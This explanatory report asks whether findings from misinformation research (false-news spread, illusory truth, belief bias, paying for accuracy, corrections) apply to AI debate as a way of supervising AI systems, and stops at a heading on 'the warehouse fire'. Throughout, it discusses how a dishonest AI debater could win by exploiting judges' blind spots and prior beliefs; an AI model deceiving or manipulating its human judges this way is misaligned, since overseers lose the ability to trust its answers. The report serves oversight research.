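# Do the findings of misinformation research apply to AI debate?

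## What is AI debate, and why does misinformation research seem to count against it?

AI debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge, usually a person, reads the exchange and decides which won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It assumes that defending a false answer is harder than showing that it is false.

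People who study misinformation (false or misleading information, whether or not it is meant to deceive) have collected a good deal of evidence suggesting that falsehoods can have an advantage over the truth. False stories have spread further than true ones on social media, and people keep reasoning from claims even after accepting that they are false. If judges of AI debates are misled in the same ways, rewarding AI systems for winning would reward them for deceiving people.

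### The problem and the protocol

Irving and colleagues start from the ways a person can teach a machine. For some tasks, such as labelling a photograph or steering a robot gripper to pick up a block, the person can show the machine what to do. For others, such as controlling a robot's joints so that it does a backflip, most people could not perform the task themselves but can see whether the robot succeeded.

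People cannot judge some of an AI system's answers, because the subject is too hard or the flaw too subtle. Developers could also train the system to point out flaws in answers, but then a person has to judge whether each alleged flaw is real, and the criticism may have flaws of its own that need criticising in turn. Debate makes this process a game in which two systems keep criticising each other until they reach something the person can check. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A weak player cannot assess a single move by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human, but can watch two copies of AlphaZero play on from that move to the end and then count the score.

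The protocol has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. (The two answers may be the same.)
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge's only instruction can be to pick whoever said the most useful true thing. The debates and verdicts all happen during training. Once the systems have learned from enough verdicts, a user can ask a question and take the opening answer without a debate.

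Both debaters in this protocol choose which answer to argue for, and neither is told to lie. The hope is that both will choose the true answer. When only one does, this report calls that one the honest debater and the one arguing for the false answer the dishonest debater.

The example in the 2018 proposal is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge favours Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the judge switches to Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge switches back to Bali.

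The judge's feeling of certainty doesn't end the debate. After the opening answers the judge may have felt quite sure about Bali, but only because passports hadn't come to mind. The exchange ends when one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. A great deal also goes unsaid. Nobody mentions that Bali has nicer beaches, or that Alaska is pleasant in summer. The debaters follow one line of argument and must stick to it: if Alice had dropped Alaska halfway through and proposed Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bali had beaten the answer she came in with. A single line can stand in for the whole tree of possible arguments because strong opponents picked it, each going for the other's weakest point. (An argument from complexity theory backs this up, given a judge who is reliable enough.)

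An experimenter can also detect when the procedure is failing, by asking the judge for an opinion as the debate goes on. If that opinion still flips with each new statement at the end, the debate hasn't settled anything.

### The central claim

Irving and colleagues state the assumption this way: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They call this their central claim and immediately add that whether it is true in a particular setting is an empirical question.

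If the claim holds, they hope debate will reach a good equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone. Both debaters would then tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because a lie would let the opponent win easily. If the claim fails for some kind of question, the same pressure to win trains the systems to tell whatever falsehoods judges tend to accept.

The proposal offered some evidence, but very little of it was about people. The main experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two programs that could see the digit debated what it was, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge, also a program, saw only the six pixels that the debaters chose to reveal. It identified the digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels, and sided with the honest debater on 88.9% of the images when given six pixels from a debate. The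 second figure depended on making the dishonest debater name its false digit in advance. When the dishonest debater could change its answer during the debate and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time.

So an honest debater can have an advantage, and the advantage grows when the liar has to commit to one answer. But the debaters could not lie about the pixels, and the judge was a fixed image classifier with no opinions about the world. Irving and colleagues also played a version with people, who argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog and could each reveal one pixel. They report that lying was extremely difficult, but the games were informal and they left proper experiments for later. They also grant that someone could accept this result and still doubt that debate would work on a complex moral question.

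In the central claim, "harder" could mean that something takes more effort or that it is less likely to win. The digit experiment measured winning, which is what matters for debate because training rewards only the verdict. The claim also assumes that the debaters are evenly matched. Irving and colleagues accept that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he cannot refute, so they propose having the same AI model play both parts.

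An intuitive argument also supports the claim. Someone who invents a false answer has to keep it consistent with everything the opponent might bring up, while the opponent only needs to find one flaw and doesn't have to offer a full alternative. In the holiday example, Alice weakened the case for Bali with one fact about passports, without having to show that Alaska was a good choice.

### Brandolini's law

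The best-known statement of the opposite view is a January 2013 tweet by Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, who wrote that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. People now call this Brandolini's law. He had been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and then watched the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi on a political talk show.

Brandolini's law is an aphorism. Brandolini didn't measure anything, and no study supports the "order of magnitude". People usually support it with anecdotes, which they choose because they fit. For example, Jeff Yates, a Canadian journalist who covers disinformation, said he spent three days checking a video about Covid-19 that had taken fifteen minutes to make.

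That doesn't make the law wrong. The economist Frédéric Bastiat made much the same complaint in 1845, when he wrote that his adversaries could state a half-truth in a few words while he needed long and dry dissertations to show that it was incomplete. But the law is about how much effort a refutation takes, while the central claim is about who wins. A refutation might take ten times as much effort as the lie and still beat it every time, provided that somebody makes the effort and the judge waits to hear the result. Yates did finish his fact-check. We can't use the law to determine whether a debate gives the honest side enough room to do the same, because that depends on the debate's turns and time limits.

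### Three asymmetries

Jonathan Swift wrote in 1710 that "Falsehood flies, and truth comes limping after it". Unlike Brandolini, he was complaining about speed and about corrections that come after the damage. These sayings contain at least three separate claims, though people tend to quote them as if they all made the same point.

Three claims from misinformation research seem to count against AI debate. The first is that a falsehood takes less effort to make than to refute. The second is that a falsehood reaches more people than the truth does. The third is that a falsehood continues to shape someone's reasoning after they have accepted a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect.

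People understandably treat these three asymmetries as one, because the famous cases involve all of them. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a fraudulent paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. Other researchers then had to do extensive research to show that there was no link (production). The story reached far beyond the readers of medical journals (spread), and many people still believed it after the journal had retracted the paper (persistence). We can't tell from a case like this which asymmetry did the damage. That matters a lot for AI debate, because a debate might remove one asymmetry and leave the others unchanged.

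Production and persistence are both relevant to someone weighing a claim against its rebuttal, so they remain concerns for a judge. Spread is easier to deal with, though its evidence is the best known.

### How falsehood spreads

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, took rumours that six fact-checking organisations had investigated and traced them through Twitter from 2006 to 2017. They counted in cascades, a cascade being one original tweet plus the unbroken chain of retweets that follows from it. They had about 126,000 cascades, involving some 3 million people. (Their abstract refers to 126,000 "stories", which is misleading: by the count in Science News, the cascades concerned only about 2,400 separate news stories.)

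True news rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. The truth took about six times as long as falsehood to reach 1,500 people. Falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true news, even after controlling for the age, activity and following of the account that started the cascade.

Vosoughi and colleagues favoured novelty as the explanation for why false news spread more than true news. They compared the rumours with a sample of what about 5,000 users had seen in the previous 60 days, and the false rumours were less similar to it than the true ones were. Replies to false rumours also contained more words expressing surprise and disgust. This evidence is suggestive, but the researchers decline to say that novelty causes retweets. Popularity couldn't account for the gap, because the people who spread false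 news had fewer followers than those who spread true news. Automated accounts couldn't either, since removing them left the main conclusions unchanged.

Fact-checkers may pick unusual rumours, so three students checked a further 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had looked at. They found nearly the same pattern.

Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalyzed this result in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*. They noticed that the measures of spread depend on one another. A cascade that reaches many people will usually be deeper and broader than one that reaches few, so "farther, deeper and more broadly" might be one difference counted several times. When they compared the structure of samples of true and false cascades with matching sizes, almost all of the reported differences disappeared.

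In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, Ugander explained that if a false story and a true story have each reached 100 people, for example, they will have spread in much the same way, but the false story was more likely to reach that many. Juul's simulations in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?* show how this can happen. In standard epidemic models, a more infectious disease produces more large outbreaks, but among outbreaks of any given size the pattern of who infected whom is the same.

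The reanalysis therefore does not overturn the main finding of 2018, that false news reached more people. It does remove the suggestion that false news takes some special route through a network. The remaining difference is in infectiousness, meaning that a person who meets a false story is, on average, more likely to pass it on than someone who meets a true one. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) supports this at the level of single retweets. It reports differences in how users share true and false rumours, and those differences remained after controlling for the size of the cascade.

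Even that may not describe most people. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, linked 16,442 Twitter accounts to public voter registration records to study what individuals saw and shared. Across the whole panel, 5.0% of the political links in people's feeds came from fake news sources. But 1% of the accounts received 80% of those links, and 0.1% of the accounts (about sixteen) did nearly 80% of the sharing. These heavy sharers typically tweeted 71 times a day, compared with 0.1 times for the typical member of the panel, and the researchers suspect that software helped run many of their accounts.

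Among everyone else, Grinberg and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people shared fake and genuine news that they had seen and that came from a source that suited their politics. This seems to conflict with the 70% figure, though the two studies measured slightly different things. Vosoughi and colleagues classified individual stories as true or false, while Grinberg and colleagues classified whole publishers and left the heaviest users out of this comparison. An ordinary person's preference for sharing falsehoods therefore seems less certain than the fame of the 2018 study suggests.

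Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, reviewed this kind of research and concluded that exposure to false content is low on average and concentrated in a small group of people who look for it. They also warn against treating what people share as a guide to what they see or believe. They cite Facebook data in which fake news sites received 7.0% of clicks on links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times, compared with 2.5% in data representative of everything people clicked on. The links people share publicly evidently differ from the ones they read.

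Other researchers find this picture too reassuring. Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away ‘Fake News’* describes a vigorous dispute in the field, and mentions a *Nature* commentary arguing that online misinformation threatens democracy even more than people think. But the dispute is about harm to whole societies, so its outcome need not affect the prospects of AI debate.

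### Why a judge is not a sharer

Someone scrolling through Twitter chooses a few of hundreds of items to share with friends and strangers. Truth is at most one consideration in that choice. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) likens this sharing to gossip, because people pass news on for social reasons, and sharing a false story does not show that they believed it. A striking story makes the sharer seem interesting, and a person can share it without ever considering whether it is true.

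A judge makes no such choice. The question comes from somebody else, both answers arrive together, and the judge has to say which is right. A dull true answer can't lose by going unnoticed, because the judge has it on the page. There is also no audience to impress, unless someone adds one. (Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several judges. If those judges could watch one another's votes come in, something like a cascade might start up again, which is a good reason to have them vote separately.)

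The measurements also differ, since a study of spread counts how many people a claim reached, while a debate ends in a single verdict. A rumour could reach 100,000 people, convince hardly any of them, and still count as a success for falsehood in the Twitter data. The danger for debate is a lie that nearly everyone believes on reading it, and retweet counts would miss that lie if nobody passed it on.

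It is quite possible that the features that make people share a story, such as surprise and disgust, also make a judge believe it. The Twitter studies can't show this, because none of them measured belief. Showing that vivid falsehoods win over careful readers would require experiments in which careful readers say what they believe.

### A test for whether a finding transfers

The reasoning about spread can be made general. A finding transfers to AI debate if the cause that produced it in the original study is still at work in a debate. So there are three things to ask about any finding:

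1. What caused it?
2. Does debate remove that cause?
3. Does debate add a new cause that would lead to the same mistake?

Misinformation spreads because people choose what to pass on, largely for social reasons. The finding about spread does not apply to AI debate, because debate removes that choice and a judge working alone has nobody to pass anything on to.

To judge whether a finding applies to debate, we need to ask what causes it. Listing the differences between a debate and a Twitter feed isn't enough, because most of them are irrelevant. For example, if people cling to a corrected falsehood because of how human memory works, a polite format and a well-paid judge may not help. Nor is it enough to point out that debates and rumours both involve persuasion. When psychologists disagree about the cause of a finding, whether it applies to debate may depend on which of them is right.

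AI debate may also introduce new causes of error. In a typical misinformation experiment, a researcher writes some false statements once and shows them to everybody. An AI debater's training, by contrast, reinforces whatever wins with judges. A weakness in people's judgment that does little harm in ordinary life, because nobody has a strong reason to exploit it, could do a lot of harm in a debate.

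Those who expect debate to escape the findings about misinformation can appeal to four differences:

- The judge pays attention and has an incentive to get the answer right, while people on social media are often doing something else entirely.
- The honest debater gets as much time as the dishonest one, so the judge never hears a false claim without its rebuttal.
- The debaters narrow their dispute to one small claim, the final step, and the judge can check that claim without having to settle the whole subject.
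- Both debaters play as well as possible, which means that every lie meets the best available reply, though the lie will then be the best available one too.

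## Does paying attention, or being paid for accuracy, make people judge truth better?

Of the four differences, the judge's attention and incentive are the easiest to control. An experimenter can put the judge in a quiet room, take away their phone and promise a bonus for the right verdict. How much this helps depends on why people believe false claims, which researchers disagree about.

### Inattention and motivated reasoning

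In *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* (2022), Gordon Pennycook and David Rand attribute a meaningful part of online misinformation sharing to people who never consider whether the item is accurate. They think most people can tell true news from false and would rather not share falsehoods, but are thinking about other things when they use social media.

The rival account is that people reason towards whatever conclusion suits their group. Its best-known defender is Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale. He points out that one person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but that person can lose friends for holding the wrong opinion. So people have a reason to use their intelligence to defend what their group believes.

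In Kahan's best-known experiment, he and his colleagues gave people a small table of results and asked what it showed. Some got a table about a skin cream, and others got one about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers read the skin cream table better than everyone else. With the handgun table, their skill helped mainly when the correct reading suited their politics.

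The two accounts have different implications for AI debate. If inattention is the problem, a judge who pays attention to the debate has mostly solved it. If people instead reason towards the answer they want, an attentive and clever judge might just find better reasons for it, and an incentive would help only if it were stronger than their desire for that answer.

### Sharing a headline and judging one

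The main evidence for inattention comes from comparing what people share with what they believe. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) showed 1,015 Americans 36 real headlines from social media. Half of the headlines were true and half were entirely false, and half suited Democrats and half suited Republicans. The researchers asked one randomly chosen group whether each headline was accurate, and the other whether they would consider sharing it.

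The group judging accuracy rated true headlines as accurate 55.9 percentage points more often than false ones. In the other group, people were only 5.9 points more likely to say they would consider sharing a true headline than a false one. But whether a headline suited someone's party affected sharing more than accuracy ratings, with a difference of 19.3 points for sharing and 10.1 for accuracy. For example, one false headline claimed that police had arrested over 500 members of a migrant caravan with suicide vests. Only 15.7% of Republicans rated it as accurate, but 51.1% said they would consider sharing it.

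In a later experiment in the same paper, Pennycook and colleagues asked some people to judge each headline's accuracy immediately before deciding whether to share it, and asked others only whether they would share it. They attributed 51.2% of the willingness to share false headlines to inattention, because that portion went away when people had to think about accuracy. They attributed another 33.1% to confusion, meaning that people thought the false headline was true, and the remaining 15.8% to people being willing to share headlines they had just called inaccurate.

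*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* reports the same kind of gap for false claims about the pandemic. People were willing to share claims that they apparently could have identified as false if asked.

This is encouraging about people in general, but less so for AI debate. A debate judge is already deciding what is true, as the accuracy group was, rather than what to share, so there is no inattention of this kind to remove. Judges can still be confused about what is true, and these experiments don't show how to reduce that confusion.

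The 55.9 points also depended on the headlines. Many false political headlines are so outlandish that an ordinary reader can reject them from general knowledge. Debate is meant for questions the judge can't answer that way, and a dishonest debater would presumably choose a plausible falsehood.

### Thinking for longer

In 2020 Bence Bago, Rand and Pennycook tested how extra thinking affects belief in headlines. Each of the 1,635 participants judged every headline twice. They first answered quickly while holding a pattern in memory, which left them little capacity for reasoning, and then answered again with as much time as they liked.

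With time to think, people believed the false headlines less, and their belief in the true ones hardly changed. The gap between Democrats and Republicans stayed about the same, though on Kahan's account it should have widened, because the extra time let them rationalise. This is fairly good evidence that deliberation usually corrects first impressions of news headlines rather than just justifying them.

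But these people had only the headline and what they already knew to go on, and they could improve on a second look because they already knew enough. When people have to look for the knowledge they need, more effort can make their judgments worse. In 2024 Kevin Aslett and colleagues reported, from five experiments, that searching online to check a false news article made people more likely to believe it.

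The effect was concentrated among people whose searches had returned low-quality sources. A new falsehood often has few refutations online, and searching for its peculiar wording tends to turn up other sites that repeat it. People who made the extra effort therefore found more evidence, but most of it supported the falsehood.

That cause is largely absent from a debate, because the opposing debater has an incentive to supply whatever evidence the false claim's defenders left out, and can find it. A judge who reads only the debate is therefore in a better position than Aslett's participants were, but one who tries to be diligent by looking up a disputed phrase in a search engine is in much the same position.

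### Paying for correct answers

Researchers have tested paying people for accuracy in four experiments with 3,364 Americans. In the first, 462 people judged 16 political headlines, eight true and eight false. Half of the participants could earn a bonus of a dollar for getting 15 right, or 50 cents for 13. The experimenters counted an answer as right if it agreed with professional fact-checkers.

The people who could earn a bonus got 11.01 headlines right on average, and the others got 10.43. Payment had a clearer effect on partisanship. The tendency to believe headlines that suited one's own party more than those that suited the other party was 31% smaller among the paid participants.

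Nearly all of the improvement came from true headlines. In the first experiment, unpaid participants accepted 38% of the true headlines that favoured the other party, and paid participants accepted 52%. In the pooled data from all four experiments, payment raised belief in all eight true headlines and lowered belief in none of the false ones.

This is surprising given the result on deliberation, where extra thinking lowered belief in false headlines but didn't change belief in true ones. If payment worked only by making people think harder, the two results should be similar. The researchers suspected that paid participants were looking more closely at where a headline came from, since true headlines more often carry a recognisable newspaper's name. They tested this by removing the sources. The effect of payment then looked somewhat smaller, but the experiment had too few people to show whether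 the difference was real.

The oddity may not matter much for AI debate, because a judge has to choose between two answers and it would be enough for payment to raise belief in the true one. The small size of the effect matters more, and so does the kind of error that payment reduced. Paid participants became fairer to the other political party, but many of the questions people want AI debate to answer, such as whether a long program contains a security flaw, aren't partisan, so there may be little partisan bias for payment to reduce.

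The second experiment also showed that it matters what people are paid for. The researchers offered some people a bonus for predicting which headlines their own party would like. These people were no better at telling true headlines from false ones than people who received no bonus, and worse than people paid for accuracy. When the researchers offered a bonus for both, much of the benefit of paying for accuracy disappeared. *Accuracy and Social Motivations Shape Judgements of (Mis)Information*, a Cambridge thesis, reasonably concludes that both motives affect people's judgements and often compete, and that personality and what people happen to have read also matter.

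These results don't fully support either account of false belief. The dollar changed people's judgments without giving them any new information, so those judgments didn't reflect only what they knew. But most of the partisan gap remained. That could be because people's loyalties are worth more than a dollar to them, or because Democrats and Republicans sincerely start from different beliefs. A larger payment should narrow the gap in the first case and do very little in the second.

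### What very high stakes do

*Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2021) tested a much larger payment, though for a different set of mistakes. The study offered 1,236 college students in Nairobi either no bonus, a standard laboratory payment or 100 times that payment, which was more than a month's income.

The tasks covered four well-known errors. One was base-rate neglect, in which people ignore how common something is. For example, if a disease is very rare, most people who test positive may be healthy, even if the test is good. Another was anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards an irrelevant number. The other two were failing to think through the consequences of a hypothetical case, and giving a wrong answer because it comes to mind first.

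The students tried harder, and those with the most at stake took 40% longer to answer. But Enke and colleagues found that their performance improved only very mildly or not at all, and the money didn't come close to removing the bias in any of the tasks. The largest improvements came from people relying less on their intuitions. This suggests that payment helps people who would otherwise answer without thinking, but not those who have thought about the problem and still can't see what is wrong with their approach.

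None of these tasks involved hearing two sides of an argument. If a student ignored how rare a disease was, nobody pointed it out, but an opponent in a debate could. So the experiment is evidence about incentives, not about debate as a whole. It implies that raising the judge's bonus won't make a debate much safer if the judge has to notice mistakes unaided.

### Repetition

One such error relevant to persuasion is the illusory truth effect, in which people tend to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* describes the effect as robust across ages 5 to 80 and across many kinds of content, including trivia, news headlines, rumours and marketing claims.

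The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to take in. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that people take this feeling of ease as a sign that a claim is true, without noticing where the feeling came from. This habit is reasonable in everyday life, where a claim someone has heard many times is probably more likely to be true than one they have never heard. It misleads people only when the claims being repeated are false.

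Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021), in *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect*, tested whether paying people for accuracy would help them judge truth. They recruited 321 people on a university campus in Cologne and showed them 60 trivia statements, half of them false, for a second and a half each. The participants then judged those 60 statements and 60 new ones as true or false. One group gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten for each wrong one, so a perfect score was worth 12 euros. The stakes were half as large for a second group, and a third group had no money at stake.

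Across the three groups, people called 63.3% of the old statements true and 50.7% of the new ones. The group playing for 12 euros took longer over each answer than the unpaid group, about 4.2 seconds compared with 3.8. But Speckmann and Unkelbach found no reliable reduction in the effect of repetition, and the paid groups did not get more answers right. (An exploratory comparison hinted that the effect was slightly smaller with payment, but the hint did not survive the removal of two participants who had answered "false" to everything.)

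Payment could not have done much here because the participants mostly didn't know the answers. They were right about 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who has no idea whether the first windmills were built in Persia can't work it out by trying harder. If this were the whole explanation, the illusory truth effect would be a problem only for judges who knew nothing about the subject, and they could get the missing information from the debaters.

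Lisa Fazio and colleagues tested this in 2015 by including statements that people were likely to know about. *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models* reanalysed one of their experiments, in which 39 people judged 176 statements, half true and half false. Half of the statements concerned common knowledge (such as which ocean is the largest) and half concerned obscure facts (such as the surname of Billy the Kid). The participants had already seen half of the statements. Fazio and colleagues found that repetition influenced people's judgments even when they knew the correct answer.

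Repetition makes people more likely to believe falsehoods on topics they know about, but the effect is limited. In the first experiment of *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, one group saw a set of statements of which 30% were true. Participants in that group called false statements on topics that people knew about true 15.2% of the time when the statements were new and 25.4% of the time when they had seen them before. They still rejected about three quarters of the repeated falsehoods.

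Thinking about truth early enough can prevent the effect. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* reports that repetition doesn't increase belief when people judge the statements for accuracy the first time they see them. Speckmann and Unkelbach note that other researchers have found that warning people about the false statements reduces the effect if the warning comes before the first exposure, but not if it comes just before the final judgment.

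Their own participants knew in advance that half of the statements would be false, and repetition still influenced them. But the instructions described the first part of the experiment as memory research, and the statements went by too quickly for anyone to consider them properly.

A debate judge, by contrast, knows from the start that at least one debater may be wrong, and weighs each claim as it arrives. That ought to weaken the illusory truth effect considerably. It would help less with claims the judge had already heard many times, on television or from friends, without thinking to check them, because any incentive to be accurate would begin only with the debate.

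### Errors the judge does not notice

The Moses illusion is another way people can miss a falsehood despite knowing the truth. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, even though many of them know that the Ark was Noah's.

Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, asked people 40 questions, half of which contained a false detail, such as Moses taking the animals onto the Ark. Every question was multiple-choice and included the option that it couldn't be answered. The instructions warned participants that this would be true of some questions, but they still missed the false detail in about half of the questions that had one. In one of the experiments, the researchers also tested whether participants knew the correct details, for instance by asking who took the animals onto the Ark. Participants missed the false detail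 52% of the time even when they knew the correct one.

Paying people for accuracy made a small difference. In one experiment, people who could earn up to 12 euros fell for an average of 8.05 of the 20 false questions, compared with 9.58 for people who earned no bonus. A second experiment with clearer wording found a smaller difference, 7.49 compared with 8.24, which could have been due to chance. Payment did not increase the number of correct answers in either experiment. Some of the people with more money at stake seem to have skipped questions rather than risk a wrong answer.

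Some errors come from carelessness, and incentives reduce these by making judges look carefully enough to get the answer right. Other errors are ones that judges can't notice, and looking carefully doesn't help with these because nothing feels wrong. A repeated claim feels familiar, just as a true claim does, and the question about Moses feels like an ordinary question.

The distinction is imperfect, since the Moses illusion shrank slightly when people had money at stake. But it explains why payment often makes people slower without making them more accurate. A bonus gives people a reason to correct the mistakes they suspect, and they spend the extra time on those.

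Debate could remove some errors that paying for accuracy doesn't, such as the Moses illusion, because an opponent can point them out. If Alice builds her argument on a claim about Moses and the Ark, Bob can say that it was Noah, and nearly every judge will immediately see that he is right. It is less clear that Bob can correct a false claim that the judge actually believes.

### When the judge already has an opinion

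The argument "All birds lay eggs, and penguins lay eggs, so penguins are birds" is invalid. The same reasoning would prove that platypuses are birds, since they lay eggs too. People spot the mistake much more easily in the platypus version, where the conclusion is false, than in the penguin version, where it is true. This tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion, instead of by whether the conclusion follows, is called belief bias.

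Belief bias doesn't depend on group loyalty, since it occurs even with topics like penguins, where group loyalty isn't at stake. It is therefore a separate obstacle from the motivated reasoning Kahan describes, although the two often occur together. A judge who has no stake in the answer and wants to be right can still accept a bad argument for something they believe.

In the classic experiment on real opinions, from 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave descriptions of two invented studies to 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. One study seemed to show that the death penalty deters murder, and the other that it doesn't. Students on each side found the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted, and picked out flaws in the other one. Psychologists call this biased assimilation. By the end, students on both sides also said that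 their original views had become stronger.

The claim that the students' views became stronger has not held up well. Lord and colleagues asked them how much their opinions had changed, which people may not report accurately. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later measured opinions directly in large survey experiments, including one on the death penalty, and found no sign that unwelcome evidence pushes people further in the opposite direction.

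If good evidence against a judge's opinion strengthened that opinion, the honest debater would do best by not presenting it. Enough unwelcome evidence can still change the verdict of a judge who merely discounts it, but a debate is short, and the honest debater may run out of turns first.

In 2026, Deans-Browne and Singmann reported in *Cognition* that people's prior beliefs influenced their ratings of everyday arguments more than the quality of the arguments did. For debate to work, the judge's verdict has to follow the quality of the arguments, so this finding is close to the worst case for an unaided judge.

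Relying on prior belief can be reasonable, though. If a study claims that a man can see through walls, a reader is right to examine it more harshly than a study with an ordinary result. Prior beliefs contain evidence that the debaters may not have mentioned, and they help the judge when they are correct, as they usually are for many everyday questions. They can mislead the judge on questions where most people confidently believe something false, and experiments have since tested debate on judges who hold such beliefs.

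### The remedies that debate's inventors proposed

Irving and colleagues raised this problem in their original 2018 proposal, in a section on whether people simply believe whatever they want to hear. If Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes, Bob's rebuttal may depend on premises that both debaters know are true but the judge rejects. The judge then thinks Alice is obviously right and Bob is obviously wrong.

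Their theoretical argument implies that once people judge well enough, the AI systems' own abilities mainly limit what debate can do. They didn't know whether people judge that well, and listed several things to try in case people don't.

Taking a majority vote of several judges improves accuracy if each judge is more likely to be right than wrong and their mistakes are independent. If each of five judges has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right 68% of the time. But if a common false belief lowers each judge's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only 32% of the time, which is worse than asking one judge.

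Irving and colleagues also suggested identifying people who judge well and giving their judgments more weight. They cite research in which cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted how much belief bias a person showed. If Kahan is right, ability alone would be a poor basis for choosing judges on political questions, because the most able people may also be the best at defending their own side. Open-mindedness seems safer, if it can be measured without relying on candidates' descriptions of themselves.

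Another idea is to change the conditions in which people judge. There is evidence that people score higher on science tests when the instructions direct them towards what is known and away from what they personally believe. Time pressure affected belief bias in two studies but not in a third, so giving judges more time seems sensible but may not achieve much.

In more recent work on supervising AI, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes human judgment under time pressure as a source of errors that then get trained into AI systems. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), leaves open whether more time for reflection would help overall. If judges spend longer on each verdict, developers get fewer verdicts to train on.

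The next suggestion was to settle for knowing which questions people can't judge with confidence, and not to rely on debate for those. A related idea in the AISI agenda is to give more weight to verdicts in which the judge feels confident. Both ideas require judges to know when they are likely to be wrong. Judges may know this when a question confuses them, but not when they make errors they can't notice. They feel sure of those verdicts, so weighting by confidence would give the errors more influence.

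Payment may not improve this kind of self-knowledge much either. Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf (2025), in *Reducing cheap talk?*, paid people up to five cents per judgment for accurately predicting which words they would later remember. Payment only slightly improved how well their predictions separated the words they would recall from the words they would forget. This is weak evidence, because predicting one's memory for a list of words is very different from knowing whether one has understood an argument about biology, but it fits the pattern of the other incentive studies.

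The last suggestion was that people might learn to judge better through teaching or practice. It also seems the most natural, since court judges and sports referees improve with training. Elsewhere, Irving and colleagues propose measuring progress on all of this by choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers are prone to bias and checking whether the bias shrinks as the debates get longer. They also point out that strong debaters would try to influence the judge's belief bias. That would help if belief bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, but otherwise it would do harm.

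### What a judge can be paid for

People can be paid for accuracy only if someone knows which answers are correct. In every payment experiment described above, someone did. Fact-checkers had already examined the headlines, and Speckmann and Unkelbach knew whether their statements were true, such as the claim that the first windmills were Persian. Researchers who test AI debate can do the same by choosing questions that have a reference answer and paying judges a bonus when their verdict matches it. Researchers who don't do this often pay judges for their time instead.

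The questions for which people want AI debate have no reference answer. If the developers of an AI system already knew whether its plan for a power grid was safe, they wouldn't need a debate about it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes the more general point about research tasks that are hard to supervise: people's approval of the work does not show that the work is correct. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, include the limits of people's expertise among the five main bottlenecks in supervising AI. (Irving is one of the authors.)

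So an experiment that pays judges bonuses for correct verdicts gives them a better incentive than they could have in actual use. Hourly pay rewards judges for turning up, and perhaps for appearing to work hard, rather than for accuracy. Paying judges for agreeing with each other would be easy to arrange, but it would reward them for guessing what the others will say. That is worryingly similar to the experiment in which people earned money for predicting what their party would like.

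The most practical way to pay judges for accuracy is probably to mix in questions with known answers and base their pay on how they do on those. This gives judges feedback to learn from and, as long as they can't tell which questions are which, a reason to be careful on all of them. However, the questions with known answers are ones that somebody could settle without the debate. A judge could earn the full bonus on them and still be wrong about harder questions, without the judge or the person paying noticing.

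## Does equal time for rebuttal undo a false claim?

Corrections to a false story on social media usually come late, if at all, and often don't reach the people who saw the story. Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler tracked the web browsing of a sample of Americans around the 2016 election and found that fact-checks of false articles almost never reached the people who had read them. Corrections from other users tend to be only a line or two long. *The Small Effect of Short User Corrections on Misinformation* (2025) reports that such corrections had small effects in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, and that adding a link to a fact-check was unlikely to make them much more effective.

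If Alice makes a false claim in an AI debate, Bob's rebuttal goes to the same judge in the next turn. If both debaters are copies of one model, Bob is also as capable as Alice. Evidence about corrections that came late or never came therefore has little bearing on debate. The relevant experiments are those in which people read the correction and researchers measured its effect on them.

### The warehouse fire

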